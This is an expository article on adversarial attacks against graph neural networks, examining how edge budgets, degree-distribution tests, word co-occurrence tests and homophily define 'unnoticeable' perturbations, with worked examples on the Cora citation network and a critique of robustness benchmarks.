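# Unnoticeability constraints in attacks on graph neural networks, and whether robustness benchmarks can be trusted

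## Graph neural networks, attacks on them, and what "unnoticeable" means

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network of items (nodes) joined by links (edges). It classifies a node using the features of that node and its neighbours. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes GNNs as the default model for such data, with uses including recommendation, fraud detection and drug discovery. An adversarial attack on a GNN is a small, deliberate change to the network, often a few added edges, that makes the model give a wrong answer. Researchers want these changes to be "unnoticeable", a term borrowed from work on images. Which models look robust in their experiments depends a good deal on the rule they use to define "unnoticeable".

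### Classifying papers by their words and citations

The usual small test case is Cora, a citation network of 2,708 computer science papers. Each node is a paper and each edge a citation, with its direction ignored. A paper's features are 1,433 zeros and ones, which record the dictionary words that occur in it. According to *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), the dictionary consists of the word stems that occur ten or more times in the collection. The task is to sort the papers into seven topics, which *TAGLAS* (2024), a catalogue of graph datasets, lists as theory, reinforcement learning, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, case-based methods and rule learning. The same catalogue gives 10,556 edges. That figure counts every link in both directions, so there are 5,278 links. (Some papers give a slightly higher count, 5,429.)

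Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), the model that most later work attacks. They trained it on Cora with 20 labelled papers per topic, 140 in all, and it classified 81.5% of 1,000 test papers correctly. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses the papers' words but not the citations between them, got 55.1%. Using the citations, which are the graph's edges, therefore adds about 26 percentage points of accuracy. An attacker who falsifies edges can push the GCN's accuracy below that of the MLP, which is unaffected because it doesn't use edges.

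One layer of a GCN computes, for each node $i$,

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\Big).$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers that describes node $i$ at layer $l$ (at the start, its words), $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $\tilde d_i$ is the number of neighbours plus one, because every node counts as its own neighbour. The weights $W^{(l)}$ come from training and are the same for all nodes. The function $\sigma$ usually replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer computes a weighted average over each node's neighbourhood. Kipf and Welling stack two such layers, so a prediction also depends on the neighbours of neighbours. A last step converts the output into a probability for each topic.

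A small made-up case shows what one edge can do. Take a single layer, leave out $\sigma$, and consider only two topics. Multiplying a paper's words by $W$ then gives one number, its score for neural networks minus its score for theory, and the model answers "neural networks" if the weighted sum is positive. Suppose that paper $v$ has a score of 0.4 and a single neighbour $a$, which has a score of 0.8 and no other links. Both have $\tilde d = 2$, so the sum for $v$ is

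$$\frac{0.4}{2} + \frac{0.8}{2} = 0.6.$$

Now the attacker links $v$ to $w$, a theory paper with a score of −2 and one earlier link. Both $v$ and $w$ now have $\tilde d = 3$, and the sum becomes

$$\frac{0.4}{3} + \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{6}} - \frac{2}{3} \approx -0.21.$$

The model's prediction for $v$ switches to "theory", though the words in $v$ are the same. The new edge adds the score of $w$ to the sum and reduces the weight on the existing terms. Predictions for well-connected papers are harder to change. If $v$ had nine neighbours like $a$, the same edge would only lower its sum from 1.65 to 1.22.

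Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, noted that a prediction based on many nodes might be harder to upset, but also that one manipulated node might mislead the model about many others. Before anyone had tried an attack, it was not obvious which effect would be stronger. Their attack, Nettack, showed that a few changes were enough to make the accuracy of the models of the time drop sharply.

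### Homophily by labels and by features

Averaging over neighbours helps when the neighbours resemble the node. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to be alike, and "alike" has two common meanings.

By labels, two nodes are alike if they belong to the same class. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*, give citation networks as the typical example, since papers mostly cite papers from their own area; in a supply chain, by contrast, suppliers link to manufacturers and not to one another. The simplest measure is edge homophily, the fraction of edges that join nodes with the same label:

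$$h_{edge} = \frac{|\{\{u,v\}\in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|}.$$

*Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (Platonov, Babenko and colleagues, 2022) reports an edge homophily of 0.81 for Cora, meaning that 81% of its links join papers on the same topic. About a thousand links therefore join papers on different topics before any attack.

Edge homophily can be misleading because, if one class is much larger than the others, most edges will join nodes of the same class by chance alone. Platonov and colleagues found a dataset whose edge homophily drops from 0.84 to 0.02 after a correction for chance (Cora's only drops to 0.77). Mironov and Prokhorenkova compared several label-based measures on pairs of molecular graphs, and some of the measures agreed with each other on which graph was more homophilic in only about 60% of cases. A rule requiring attackers to "preserve homophily" therefore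 needs to specify the measure.

When homophily is measured by features, two nodes are alike if their features are similar, which on Cora means that the papers share many words. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, compare a node's features with the combined features of its neighbours. They use features because an attacker does not have all the labels. The defender often lacks labels too. With 140 of Cora's 2,708 papers labelled, the defender can compare the words at both ends of nearly every link but the true topics at both ends of very few. Platonov and colleagues point out that a graph can also be homophilous in its features but not in its labels, or the other way round.

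### What the attacker may change, and when

A modification attack changes the edges or features of existing nodes. Zügner and colleagues imagine a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the model's prediction for another account that the fraudster doesn't control. An injection attack adds new nodes, whose features and edges the attacker chooses, without changing the existing ones. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) consider injection more realistic because changing an existing node requires access to it.

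Attacks also differ in when they change the graph. An evasion attack changes it after training, so the weights stay fixed and only the input is corrupt. A poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns its weights from corrupt data. Researchers disagree about which deserves more attention. Zügner and colleagues stress poisoning because, in the usual Cora set-up, the model trains on the whole graph, including the unlabelled test papers, so a manipulated graph is also the training graph. Zheng and colleagues answer that most models in real use have already finished training. Their benchmark therefore uses evasion, with test nodes that the model did not see during training.

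A local attack aims at one node. A global attack aims to lower accuracy on the whole test set with a single altered graph.

The last choice is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the data, the model, its weights and any defence. A strictly black-box attacker can only query the model and see its outputs. A grey-box attacker is in between, typically with access to the graph and the training labels but not the model. Papers use these terms inconsistently. For example, the "black-box" attacker of Zheng and colleagues sees the entire graph and every label outside the test set, which others would call grey-box. In a transfer attack, an attacker without the model trains a surrogate model, computes the attack on it, and uses the altered graph against the real model. The surrogate is usually an undefended GCN, so the attack doesn't account for any defence, whereas an adaptive attack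 uses knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Under all these settings the attacker searches for the most damaging graph that the rules allow. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write an attack on edges as

$$\max_{\tilde A \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{attack}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A, X),\, y\big), \qquad \Phi(A) = \{\tilde A : \|\tilde A - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta\}.$$

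The adjacency matrix $A$ is a table with a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 elsewhere, $\tilde A$ is the altered table, $X$ holds the features, and $y$ holds the correct labels. The model $f$ has trained weights $\theta^*$, and $\ell_{attack}$ measures how wrong its predictions are. The expression $\|\tilde A - A\|_0$ counts the entries that differ between the two tables. The edge budget $\Delta$ is the largest number of edges the attacker may add or delete, and this limit is also called an L0 constraint. The factor 2 appears because each edge is in the table twice. The weights $\theta^*$ come from training on $A$ for evasion and on $\tilde A$ for poisoning, so poisoning would need a separate training run for every candidate graph.

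For an attack on a single node $v$, Zügner and colleagues maximise

$$\max_{c \neq c_{old}} \ln Z_{v,c} - \ln Z_{v,c_{old}},$$

where $Z_{v,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. The quantity turns positive at the moment when some other class overtakes the old one.

Attacks that inject new nodes need different limits. Chen and colleagues cap the number of new nodes and the number of links each may have, and they keep every feature value between the smallest and largest values in the data.

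Nobody solves these problems exactly. In Cora, an attacker could link or unlink any of 3,665,278 pairs of papers, and there are nearly seven trillion ways to choose two of those pairs. Nettack flips one edge at a time, choosing the best flip at each step. Other attacks let edges take fractional values during the search so that they can follow a gradient, then round the values at the end. A failed attack therefore shows only that its search found nothing. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that an attack gives an upper bound on robustness, which a better attack can only lower.

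An unnoticeability constraint is any rule meant to keep changes to the graph from being detected or from altering its meaning. The set $\Phi(A)$ imposes these constraints, and in the formula above the only one is the edge budget.

### Why images have a judge and graphs do not

In image classification, an attacker is typically allowed to change each pixel by only a small amount, so an altered photograph of a cat looks the same to a person. The person would not suspect tampering and would still see a cat, so a model that now answers "dog" is wrong. As Zheng and colleagues observe, the person does not even need the original for comparison.

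It is hard to define an unnoticeable change to a graph, and Zügner and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that a graph cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount, because the smallest possible change is one whole edge. In a citation graph, adding one edge to a paper with a single citation doubles its neighbourhood. The second is that a person cannot check a large graph by eye. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes whether two graphs "look similar" as "vague and subjective". Researchers therefore compare numbers, such as how many edges differ, or how the number of links per node is distributed before and after the attack.

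Zheng and colleagues object that such comparisons need the original graph. In a poisoning attack, a defender who has the original can simply train on it, and one who lacks it has nothing to compare with. They conclude that unnoticeability should be defined by what a defender could notice, not by what an attacker chooses to hold constant. Their argument slightly oversimplifies, since a defender may have an older snapshot of the graph or a fair idea of what ordinary citations look like. But these cases also depend on what the defender knows, so they support the conclusion.

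### Two jobs for one word

With images, a person can see at a glance that a change is hard to detect and that the correct label is still the same. With graphs these are separate questions, and authors differ on which one "unnoticeable" refers to. Mujkanovic and colleagues treat unnoticeability as a proxy for an unchanged label. Chen and colleagues ask whether a database administrator or a defence could find and remove the malicious nodes.

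A change can escape detection and still destroy the graph's meaning. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, describe a simple way to do this by repeatedly choosing two random edges, $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$, and replacing them with $a$–$d$ and $c$–$b$ until none of the original edges remain. Every node keeps the same number of links, so a test that compares only those numbers finds no difference. If the links are friendships in a club and the label is a member's faction, a few well-chosen swaps can leave a member with friends only from the other faction, which changes that member's correct label.

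The idea takes more explaining on Cora, because rewiring the graph doesn't change a paper's topic, as anyone could confirm by rereading the paper. But it can change which topic the paper's words and links together best support. Gosch and colleagues define the correct answer in this second sense, using a reference classifier to represent it. They count a change as adversarial only if the reference classifier's prediction stays the same while the attacked model's prediction changes.

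Conversely, an attack can leave the correct label unchanged and still be easy to notice. Suppose a neural-networks paper has twenty genuine links, and an attacker links it to one injected paper whose word list contains all 1,433 words in the dictionary. The target's text and genuine links still place it firmly in neural networks, so its correct label doesn't change. The injected paper even obeys limits of the kind that Chen and colleagues describe, since it is one node with one link and all its feature values lie between 0 and 1, but anyone who counts the words per paper will find it immediately.

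A rule that fails at either job can make a defence look better than it is. If it allows edges that are easy to spot, a defence can score well by deleting them and still fail against less conspicuous ones. If it allows edge changes that alter a node's correct label, a model is scored as robust for keeping an answer that has become wrong. The MLP is the extreme case, since no attack on Cora's edges can affect it, yet it classifies only 55.1% of the papers correctly.

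## Edge budgets and tests on the degree distribution

The usual unnoticeability constraint limits the number of changed edges, which Gosch and colleagues call the de facto standard for attacks on graphs. Some attacks must also pass a test that compares node degrees (the number of edges each node has) before and after the attack.

### A budget for the whole graph

A global edge budget is usually a percentage of the edges in the original graph. On Cora, 5% of 5,278 edges allows 263 additions or deletions. The budget doesn't limit how many of these changes involve the same paper, so an attacker could attach 263 false links to one paper, although the average paper has only 3.9 links. The attacker could also attach one false link to each of 263 papers, nearly a tenth of the collection. One false link is enough to change the prediction for a paper like $v$ in the earlier example, which has a single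 genuine link.

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, consider such budgets far too permissive. One example is Cora-ML, a related citation network with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. Its average degree is 5.68, and most of its papers have fewer than three links. A 5% budget there allows 399 changes, about seventy times the average degree. (They give the figure as 798, which seems to count every link twice.) When they attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with budgets of 10% and 25%, most of the nodes that the attack caused it to misclassify had received more changes than they originally had links, so they may have had no genuine neighbours left.

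### A budget for each node

A local edge budget limits changes to a node according to its degree. Zügner and colleagues allow Nettack $d+2$ changes against a target with $d$ links, because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. Under this budget, the models correctly classified only 0.3% of attacked nodes with one to five links and 5% of those with more than a hundred. The budget is generous for nodes with few links, since a node with one genuine link can receive three false ones.

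Attacks on many nodes at once had no local limit until Gosch and colleagues introduced LR-BCD (locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent). It keeps the global budget and adds a limit of $\lfloor d/2 \rfloor$ changes for a node with $d$ links, or $\lfloor d/4 \rfloor$ on the large arXiv citation network. The attack works in rounds:

1. It samples a random block of node pairs, since scoring every pair in a large graph would take too much memory.
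2. It gives each pair in the block a fractional change and adjusts these fractions along the gradient, so that they grow where a change would do more damage.
3. It sorts the pairs by these values and goes down the list, accepting a change only while the global budget and the local budgets of both nodes have room.
4. It replaces the least useful pairs with new random ones and starts again. After the last round it turns the accepted changes into whole edges.

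Because the local budget is rounded down, a node with one link has a budget of zero, so the attacker cannot add or remove any of its links. A node with two or three links can take one change. The attack on $v$ in the earlier example would exceed the local budget at both $v$ and the theory paper $w$, because each starts with one link.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of an undefended GCN under a global budget of 25%, measured relative to the links of the targeted nodes. CiteSeer and PubMed are also citation networks.

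| Dataset | No attack | Global budget only | Global and local budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.9 | 44.1 | 47.9 |
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 38.0 | 48.5 |
| CiteSeer | 72.0 | 38.0 | 45.3 |
| PubMed | 77.4 | 39.3 | 52.8 |

The local limit reduces the accuracy loss by 4 to 14 percentage points, but most of the loss remains. Part of this reduction may come from the search method rather than the limit, because the attack with only a global budget selects its changes differently.

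Gosch and colleagues had another reason to want local limits, which came from their study of adversarial training, a defence that trains the model on attacked graphs. On a small social network, a model trained against attacks with only a global budget learned to ignore the edges almost entirely, so it was robust in the same way as an MLP. When they added local limits to the training attacks, the model kept using the edges.

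### Nettack's test on degrees

Zügner and colleagues doubted that a budget alone would keep a graph looking realistic, especially when a difficult target requires many changes, so they added a test on the degree distribution. In real networks, this distribution often resembles a power law. The share of nodes with degree $x$ is roughly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, so many nodes have few links and a few have very many.

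The test begins by estimating $\alpha$ for the original graph. If $n$ nodes have at least $d_{min}$ links, and their degrees are $d_1, \dots, d_n$, then

$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{d_i}{d_{min}-\frac12}\right]^{-1}.$$

It makes the same estimate for the altered graph, and a third one for the two lists of degrees put together. Next it computes how well each fitted power law explains its list. The log-likelihood that matches this estimate is

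$$\ell = n\ln(\alpha-1) + n(\alpha-1)\ln\big(d_{min}-\tfrac12\big) - \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln d_i.$$

(The formula printed in the Nettack paper is slightly different and has a plus sign before the last sum. That cannot be right for a power law, in which higher degrees are less likely.) The test statistic compares two separate fits with one shared fit:

$$\Lambda = 2\,\big(\ell_{original} + \ell_{altered} - \ell_{combined}\big).$$

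If both lists have the same $\alpha$, fitting them separately works no better than fitting them together, and $\Lambda$ is zero. The further apart the two exponents are, the larger $\Lambda$ gets.

Statisticians normally conclude that two samples differ only when $\Lambda$ exceeds 3.84, which happens by chance in one case out of twenty. Zügner and colleagues argue that someone looking for manipulation would be much more suspicious, and would accept many false alarms to miss fewer attacks. They set the p-value at 0.95 instead of 0.05, which lowers the threshold to about 0.004, and Nettack may only produce graphs with a $\Lambda$ below that. Two lists of degrees drawn independently from the same power law would fail this test 95% of the time. But an attacked graph shares nearly all its degrees with the original, so $\Lambda$ starts at zero and grows slowly, and the 95% failure rate is a poor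 guide to how many edges an attacker can change.

Nettack runs this test on every candidate edge at every step. Changing one edge alters only two degrees, so Nettack avoids recomputing everything by storing the number of counted nodes and the sum of their log degrees. For each candidate edge, it replaces the two end nodes' old log degrees in the sum with the new ones, and makes a correction if a node crosses $d_{min}$. It then computes the new $\alpha$, $\ell$ and $\Lambda$ from these two numbers in constant time. Nettack discards the edges that fail the test and picks the most damaging of the rest. It always compares against the original graph, so an attacker can't get around the threshold by taking many small steps.

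### A ten-paper example

Take ten papers joined by nine links. Six papers have one link, two have two, one has three and one has five. With $d_{min}=1$, every paper counts, and the formula gives $\alpha = 1.907$. The attacker now links two of the one-link papers to each other. Both have two links afterwards, and $\alpha$ falls to 1.806. The combined list gives 1.853, and

$$\Lambda = 2\,(-15.0709 - 17.6415 + 32.7474) \approx 0.070.$$

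This is well above 0.004, so the test rejects the edge. (With the formula as printed in the paper, the result would be about −0.03, and the edge would pass.) If the attacker instead moves one end of a link from the three-link paper to a two-link paper, the two papers swap degrees. The list of degrees is unchanged, so $\Lambda$ is exactly zero and the change passes.

The size of the graph also matters. Together, 270 copies of this small network contain 2,700 papers, about as many as Cora. In this larger graph, adding a link between two papers that have one link each gives a $\Lambda$ of only 0.0003. The attacker can add three such links before the test rejects the fourth. Under the conventional threshold of 3.84, the attacker could add more than a hundred, so the strict threshold does constrain an attacker who only adds links between poorly connected papers.

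The test constrains other attackers less, because its statistic $\Lambda$ depends on the degrees only through the average of their logarithms. Any change that keeps this average constant gives a $\Lambda$ of zero. For instance, degrees of 2 and 8 can become 4 and 4, since both pairs multiply to 16. An attacker can also offset additions with deletions. Even an attack that mostly adds links can keep the average constant if $d_{min}$ is 2, because the test then leaves out papers with only one link. When such a paper gains a link, it enters the average at the lowest possible degree and pulls it down, which can offset the increase from new links at better-connected papers.

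### Nettack's test on added words

Nettack can also change a paper's words, and each changed word uses one unit of the budget. Removing words is always allowed. For additions, Zügner and colleagues wanted to exclude combinations of words that normally never appear together, which can't be detected from how often each word occurs.

They link two words if at least one paper in the original data contains both. A random walker then starts at one of the words of paper $u$, chosen at random, and takes one step along a random link. If $S_u$ is the set of words in the paper and $d_j$ is the number of other words that word $j$ appears with, the walker reaches a new word $i$ with probability

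$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j},$$

where $E_{ij}$ is 1 if the two words have appeared together and 0 otherwise. The attacker may add the word if this probability is more than half of the highest value it could take, which is the value for a word that has appeared with every word in the paper.

Suppose a paper contains "bayesian", "inference" and "approach", and that these words appear with 10, 20 and 1,000 others. The highest sum is $0.1 + 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.151$, so a new word needs more than half of that, 0.0755. (The factor $1/|S_u|$ is the same on both sides.) A word that has appeared with "bayesian" but neither of the other two scores 0.1 and passes. One that has appeared with "inference" and "approach" but not "bayesian" scores 0.051 and fails. Words that appear with few others therefore count for more than common words. The test compares each new word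 only with the paper's original words, so an attacker can add two words that have never appeared with each other.

### Switching the tests off

Zügner and colleagues also ran Nettack without either test. The unrestricted attack steadily increased $\Lambda$. They concluded that the tests do not hinder the attack, because the restricted version still succeeded. The tests did change which words Nettack added to attack neural-networks papers. The unrestricted version added words like "david", which did not occur in that class, while the restricted version added "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", each of which already occurred there at least 25 times.

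The degree test could hardly have hindered an attack on a single node. In the network of 2,700 papers above, the most conspicuous attack that Nettack's budget allows on a paper with one link is to link it to three other papers that each have one link. This gives a $\Lambda$ of 0.0018, less than half the threshold.

A global attack makes many more changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, which poisons the training graph to lower accuracy on all test nodes. It trains a surrogate model, calculates how a small change to each edge would have altered the result of training, flips the edge with the largest effect, and repeats. Its edge budget is 5% in the main experiments, and it must also pass Nettack's degree test and may not remove a node's last link. Within these rules, it raised the error rate of a GCN from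 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, and from 6.4% to 22.5% on a network of political blogs.

On CiteSeer, Zügner and Günnemann compared versions of Metattack with and without the degree test and found that the test did not significantly limit the damage. They recommend always enforcing it, since it makes the attack less noticeable while barely reducing its effect. The result also suggests that the test rules out very little that the attacker wanted to do, so passing it is weak evidence that an attack looks harmless in other respects. The flexibility described above may partly explain this, as about 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML are additions, yet they satisfy the test.

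### Other ways to compare two graphs

*Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) uses a less formal check. It plots the degree distributions before and after the attack and describes them as "visually indistinguishable". This check is made on the finished graph, so it does not restrict the attacker during the search.

Structack, another attack on edges, uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For degrees, this test takes the share of nodes with at most $x$ links in each graph and finds the largest gap between the two shares at any $x$:

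$$D = \max_x |F_{original}(x) - F_{altered}(x)|.$$

The test would detect degrees of 2 and 8 turning into 4 and 4 if this happened often enough, because it compares whole distributions and doesn't assume a power law. But it is lenient at the conventional 5% level, where two graphs the size of Cora differ significantly only if the test statistic $D$ exceeds about 0.037, which corresponds to 100 papers. An attacker could add about fifty links between one-link papers before reaching that limit, compared with three under Nettack's threshold in the example. Structack applies the same test to clustering coefficients. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves linked, so it reflects how the links are arranged as well as how many there are.

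*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) argues that preserving degrees and word co-occurrences is usually not enough, and proposes degree assortativity as a further measure, defined as the correlation between the degrees of the nodes at the two ends of a link. It is high when well-connected nodes mostly link to one another.

### Swapped edges and shuffled features

The main weakness of degree tests is that they miss changes that preserve every node's degree, such as the edge swaps Gosch and colleagues describe in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. Nettack's $\Lambda$ and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic on degrees are both zero however many swaps the attacker makes. Assortativity also stays the same if the two nodes that trade places have equal degrees, because each link then joins nodes with the same pair of degrees as before. Clustering coefficients are harder to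 preserve because random swaps break up triangles.

In practice, the edge budget is what prevents an attacker from rewiring the whole graph. Each degree-preserving swap makes four changes, two deletions and two additions, so a 5% budget on Cora allows 65 swaps, while replacing all 5,278 links would take at least 10,556 changes. But 65 swaps are enough to replace every link of 32 papers that have two links each, and no degree test would detect this. The local limit in LR-BCD prevents it. A swap makes two changes at each of four nodes, so under the limit of $\lfloor d/2 \rfloor$ only nodes with at least four links can take part, and no node can lose all its original neighbours.

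Chen and colleagues make a similar point about features. If an attacker shuffles the word lists among the papers and leaves the links alone, the degree distribution stays the same, but a theory paper may now have the text of a paper on genetic algorithms. This is a good argument against relying on degrees alone. Such shuffling is less of a problem for Nettack's combined rules, since every added or removed word counts against the budget and the co-occurrence test would exclude many of the additions.

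### Who has the original graph?

Zheng and colleagues object that, in a poisoning attack, only a defender who already has the clean graph can compare it with the poisoned one, and that defender doesn't need the comparison. The objection applies to all these tests and to a simple count of changed edges. They add that noticing a suspicious degree distribution helps a defender little, because it doesn't identify the false edges. A defender who compares the features at the two ends of each edge can at least act on the results.

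A defender would not notice the problem during training either, because a model can fit a badly corrupted graph as well as a clean one. When Chen and colleagues replaced the labels in Cora with random ones, a GCN still reached almost 100% accuracy on its training nodes.

The researcher who designs the attack could run the test instead of the defender, since the researcher has both graphs and can use the comparison to keep the attack modest. This is a reasonable way to make attacks comparable, but we can then no longer claim that the test measures what a defender would notice. A defender who knows ordinary citation networks could still become suspicious if the degrees were far from a power law, but that judgement would be much coarser than Nettack's threshold, where a single link among thousands can decide whether an attack passes.

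Both Zheng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues respond by switching to evasion, where the defender trains on a clean graph and can compare later data with it. But if the clean graph already includes the test nodes, the defender knows too much. Gosch and colleagues, in their paper on adversarial training, prove that a defender can then get perfect robustness from any model, without improving the model itself, by storing the clean graph and using it in place of any later graph. They also trained a model that came close to this on Cora by memorising its predictions for the clean graph, and its accuracy barely changed under severe attacks. An evasion experiment therefore needs test nodes that the model has not seen. But the graph then grows even without an attack, and the defender has no clean copy of the new part to check it against. The defender can only compare general patterns, such as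 how similar linked papers usually are.

### Constraints in recent attacks

In *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) constrain their attack only with an edge budget. The attack adds links to a single target after training. They calculate that, other things being equal, a false neighbour has more influence if it has few links of its own, because a GCN gives such neighbours more weight. Links to such neighbours also shift Nettack's statistic the most, so a degree test would make these links harder to add, at least when an attacker has many targets.

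*Blackknife* (2026) has a much stricter rule on degrees. It attacks graphs with several types of link and pairs every deletion with an addition of the same type, so each target keeps the same number of links of every type. According to the paper, this removes a signal that could help detect the attack. The attack works by changing the targets' neighbours, and a test on the targets' degrees cannot detect that.

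## Why attacks connect dissimilar nodes

Edge budgets and degree tests limit how many links an attacker changes, but they hardly restrict which nodes those links join. An attacker who can choose freely usually links the target to a dissimilar node, because a GCN averages over neighbours and a dissimilar neighbour moves the average furthest.

In the earlier example, paper $v$ had a sum of 0.6, and a false link to a theory paper with a score of −2 changed its prediction. If the false neighbour has a score of $s$, the sum after the attack is $0.46 + s/3$, which is negative only when $s$ is below −1.38. If the theory papers scored only −0.5, the attacker would need three links. Every link counts equally against an edge budget, so the attacker does the most damage per link by choosing the neighbour with the most extreme score.

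Deleting links is less useful. If the attacker removes the only link of $v$, the sum for $v$ falls to 0.4 and the prediction stays the same. A deletion can only remove what a genuine neighbour contributed, and there are few genuine neighbours. On Cora, the attacker could delete one link of $v$ or add any of 2,706 others.

### Early observations

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, examined the changes that four different attacks made to a citation network. (They call it Cora-ML, but their counts of papers and words are those of Cora.) They measured how alike two papers are by the Jaccard similarity of their word lists,

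$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ is the number of words that occur in both papers and $M_{01}+M_{10}$ is the number that occur in only one. They then looked at papers that a GCN classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8. After an attack, these papers had far more neighbours with a low similarity to them. In one case, Nettack attacked a paper with three links. It deleted a link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

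Nettack could also have changed words in that experiment, but it changed none. Wu and colleagues found that attacks on features alone generally failed to change a prediction. Changing a word affects one feature, and the node's other neighbours can easily mask the change, whereas adding a neighbour affects all the features at once. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) still describes changing edges as the more effective form of poisoning.

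The four attacks also added more edges than they removed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) reports the same for Metattack, and finds that clustering coefficients fall as the attack budget grows. We would expect that fall if the added edges join unrelated parts of the graph, since such edges rarely complete a triangle. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that additions dominated in their strongest attacks on every model they tested, although deletions mattered much more in attacks on single nodes than in global ones.

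### A theorem for homophilous graphs

*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, effective attacks on a homophilous graph always lower its homophily. The paper measures homophily by labels, so a homophilous edge joins two nodes of the same class and a heterophilous edge joins nodes of different classes.

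The theorem covers a two-layer GNN without the function $\sigma$, and an attacker who changes one edge after training. The target has $d$ links, as do the nodes around it. A fraction $h$ of each node's neighbours share its class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes. The features are a blurred copy of the label, with extra weight on the node's own class. The training set contains at least one node of each of the $k$ classes. Suppose the attacker links the target to a node of another class that has $d_a$ links. The attack loss, which is the highest score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class, then changes by

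$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \frac{(d+1)(k-1)\,S}{(d_a+1)^2\,\big(d(hk-1)+k-1\big)^2},$$

$$S = d_a\big[d(hk-1)+hk+k-2\big]+(d+2)(k-1).$$

Every factor except $S$ is positive, so the sign of $S$ determines whether the new link helps the attacker. If $h$ is at least $1/k$, the level expected by chance with classes of equal size, then $hk-1$ is not negative and $S$ is positive. Adding a heterophilous edge or removing a homophilous one therefore increases the loss, and the opposite changes reduce it. Zhu and colleagues also prove that a change to the target's own links does more damage than a change two steps away.

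In this model, removing a homophilous edge does exactly as much damage as adding a heterophilous one, if the node at the other end has the same number of edges, $d_a$. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why attackers prefer to add edges, but the formula suggests a reason, because the damage shrinks quickly as $d_a$ grows. An attacker who adds an edge can choose a node with very few edges from the whole graph, while one who deletes an edge can only choose among the target's existing neighbours.

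The proof assumes, among other things, that an extra link does not dilute the influence of the target's other neighbours. It also ties features to labels, so nodes of different classes always have different features. On Cora, however, two papers on different topics may share many words, and a link between them would lower label homophily without looking odd to a defender who sees only the words. The converse of the theorem does not hold, because many changes that lower homophily do not change any prediction.

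Zhu and colleagues tested whether real attacks behave this way by letting Nettack change one edge per target and keeping the attacks that worked. FB100 is a network of Facebook users in two classes, and Snap is a network of patents in five.

| Graph | Edge homophily | Effective attacks | Additions | Lower homophily, true labels | Lower homophily, predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.80 | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
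| PubMed | 0.80 | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CiteSeer | 0.74 | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 0.53 | 112 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Snap | 0.13 | 51 | 100% | 65% | 100% |

On the three citation networks, every effective attack is consistent with the theorem. The last column uses the labels a GCN predicts on the clean graph instead of the true labels. On FB100, half of the false links join nodes of the same true class, but the GCN had misclassified the new neighbour in each case. Nettack searches for nodes that its surrogate model classifies differently, whatever their true class.

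### Graphs where unlike nodes normally link

When $h$ is below $1/k$, the expression $S$ can become negative, and a link to a node of the target's own class can then do the damage. This requires both nodes to be well connected. The target needs more than $k-2$ links, and its new neighbour needs at least

$$d_a \ge \frac{(d+2)(k-1)}{d-k+2}.$$

In such a graph, a well-connected node has neighbours mostly from other classes. In a two-layer model, that node passes their features on to the target, where they can outweigh its own.

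The exception is narrow because the homophily must also be low enough for the degrees in question. With five classes and a homophily of 0.134, as on Snap, a neighbour of the same class harms a target with 20 links only if that neighbour has at least 31 links, and it never harms a target with fewer than 12. Nettack did not use this option on FB100 or Snap, where almost all of the new neighbours it chose had one or two links and none had more than five. Attacks that increase heterophily therefore worked there too.

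GNNs are not necessarily safer on heterophilous graphs. When Nettack could change as many edges as the target node had, a GCN correctly classified none of the targets on FB100 and 2% on Snap. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) describes later work that traces the weakness of GCNs on such graphs to a mismatch between the structure seen in training and that of the attacked graph.

### Keeping a node's own features separate

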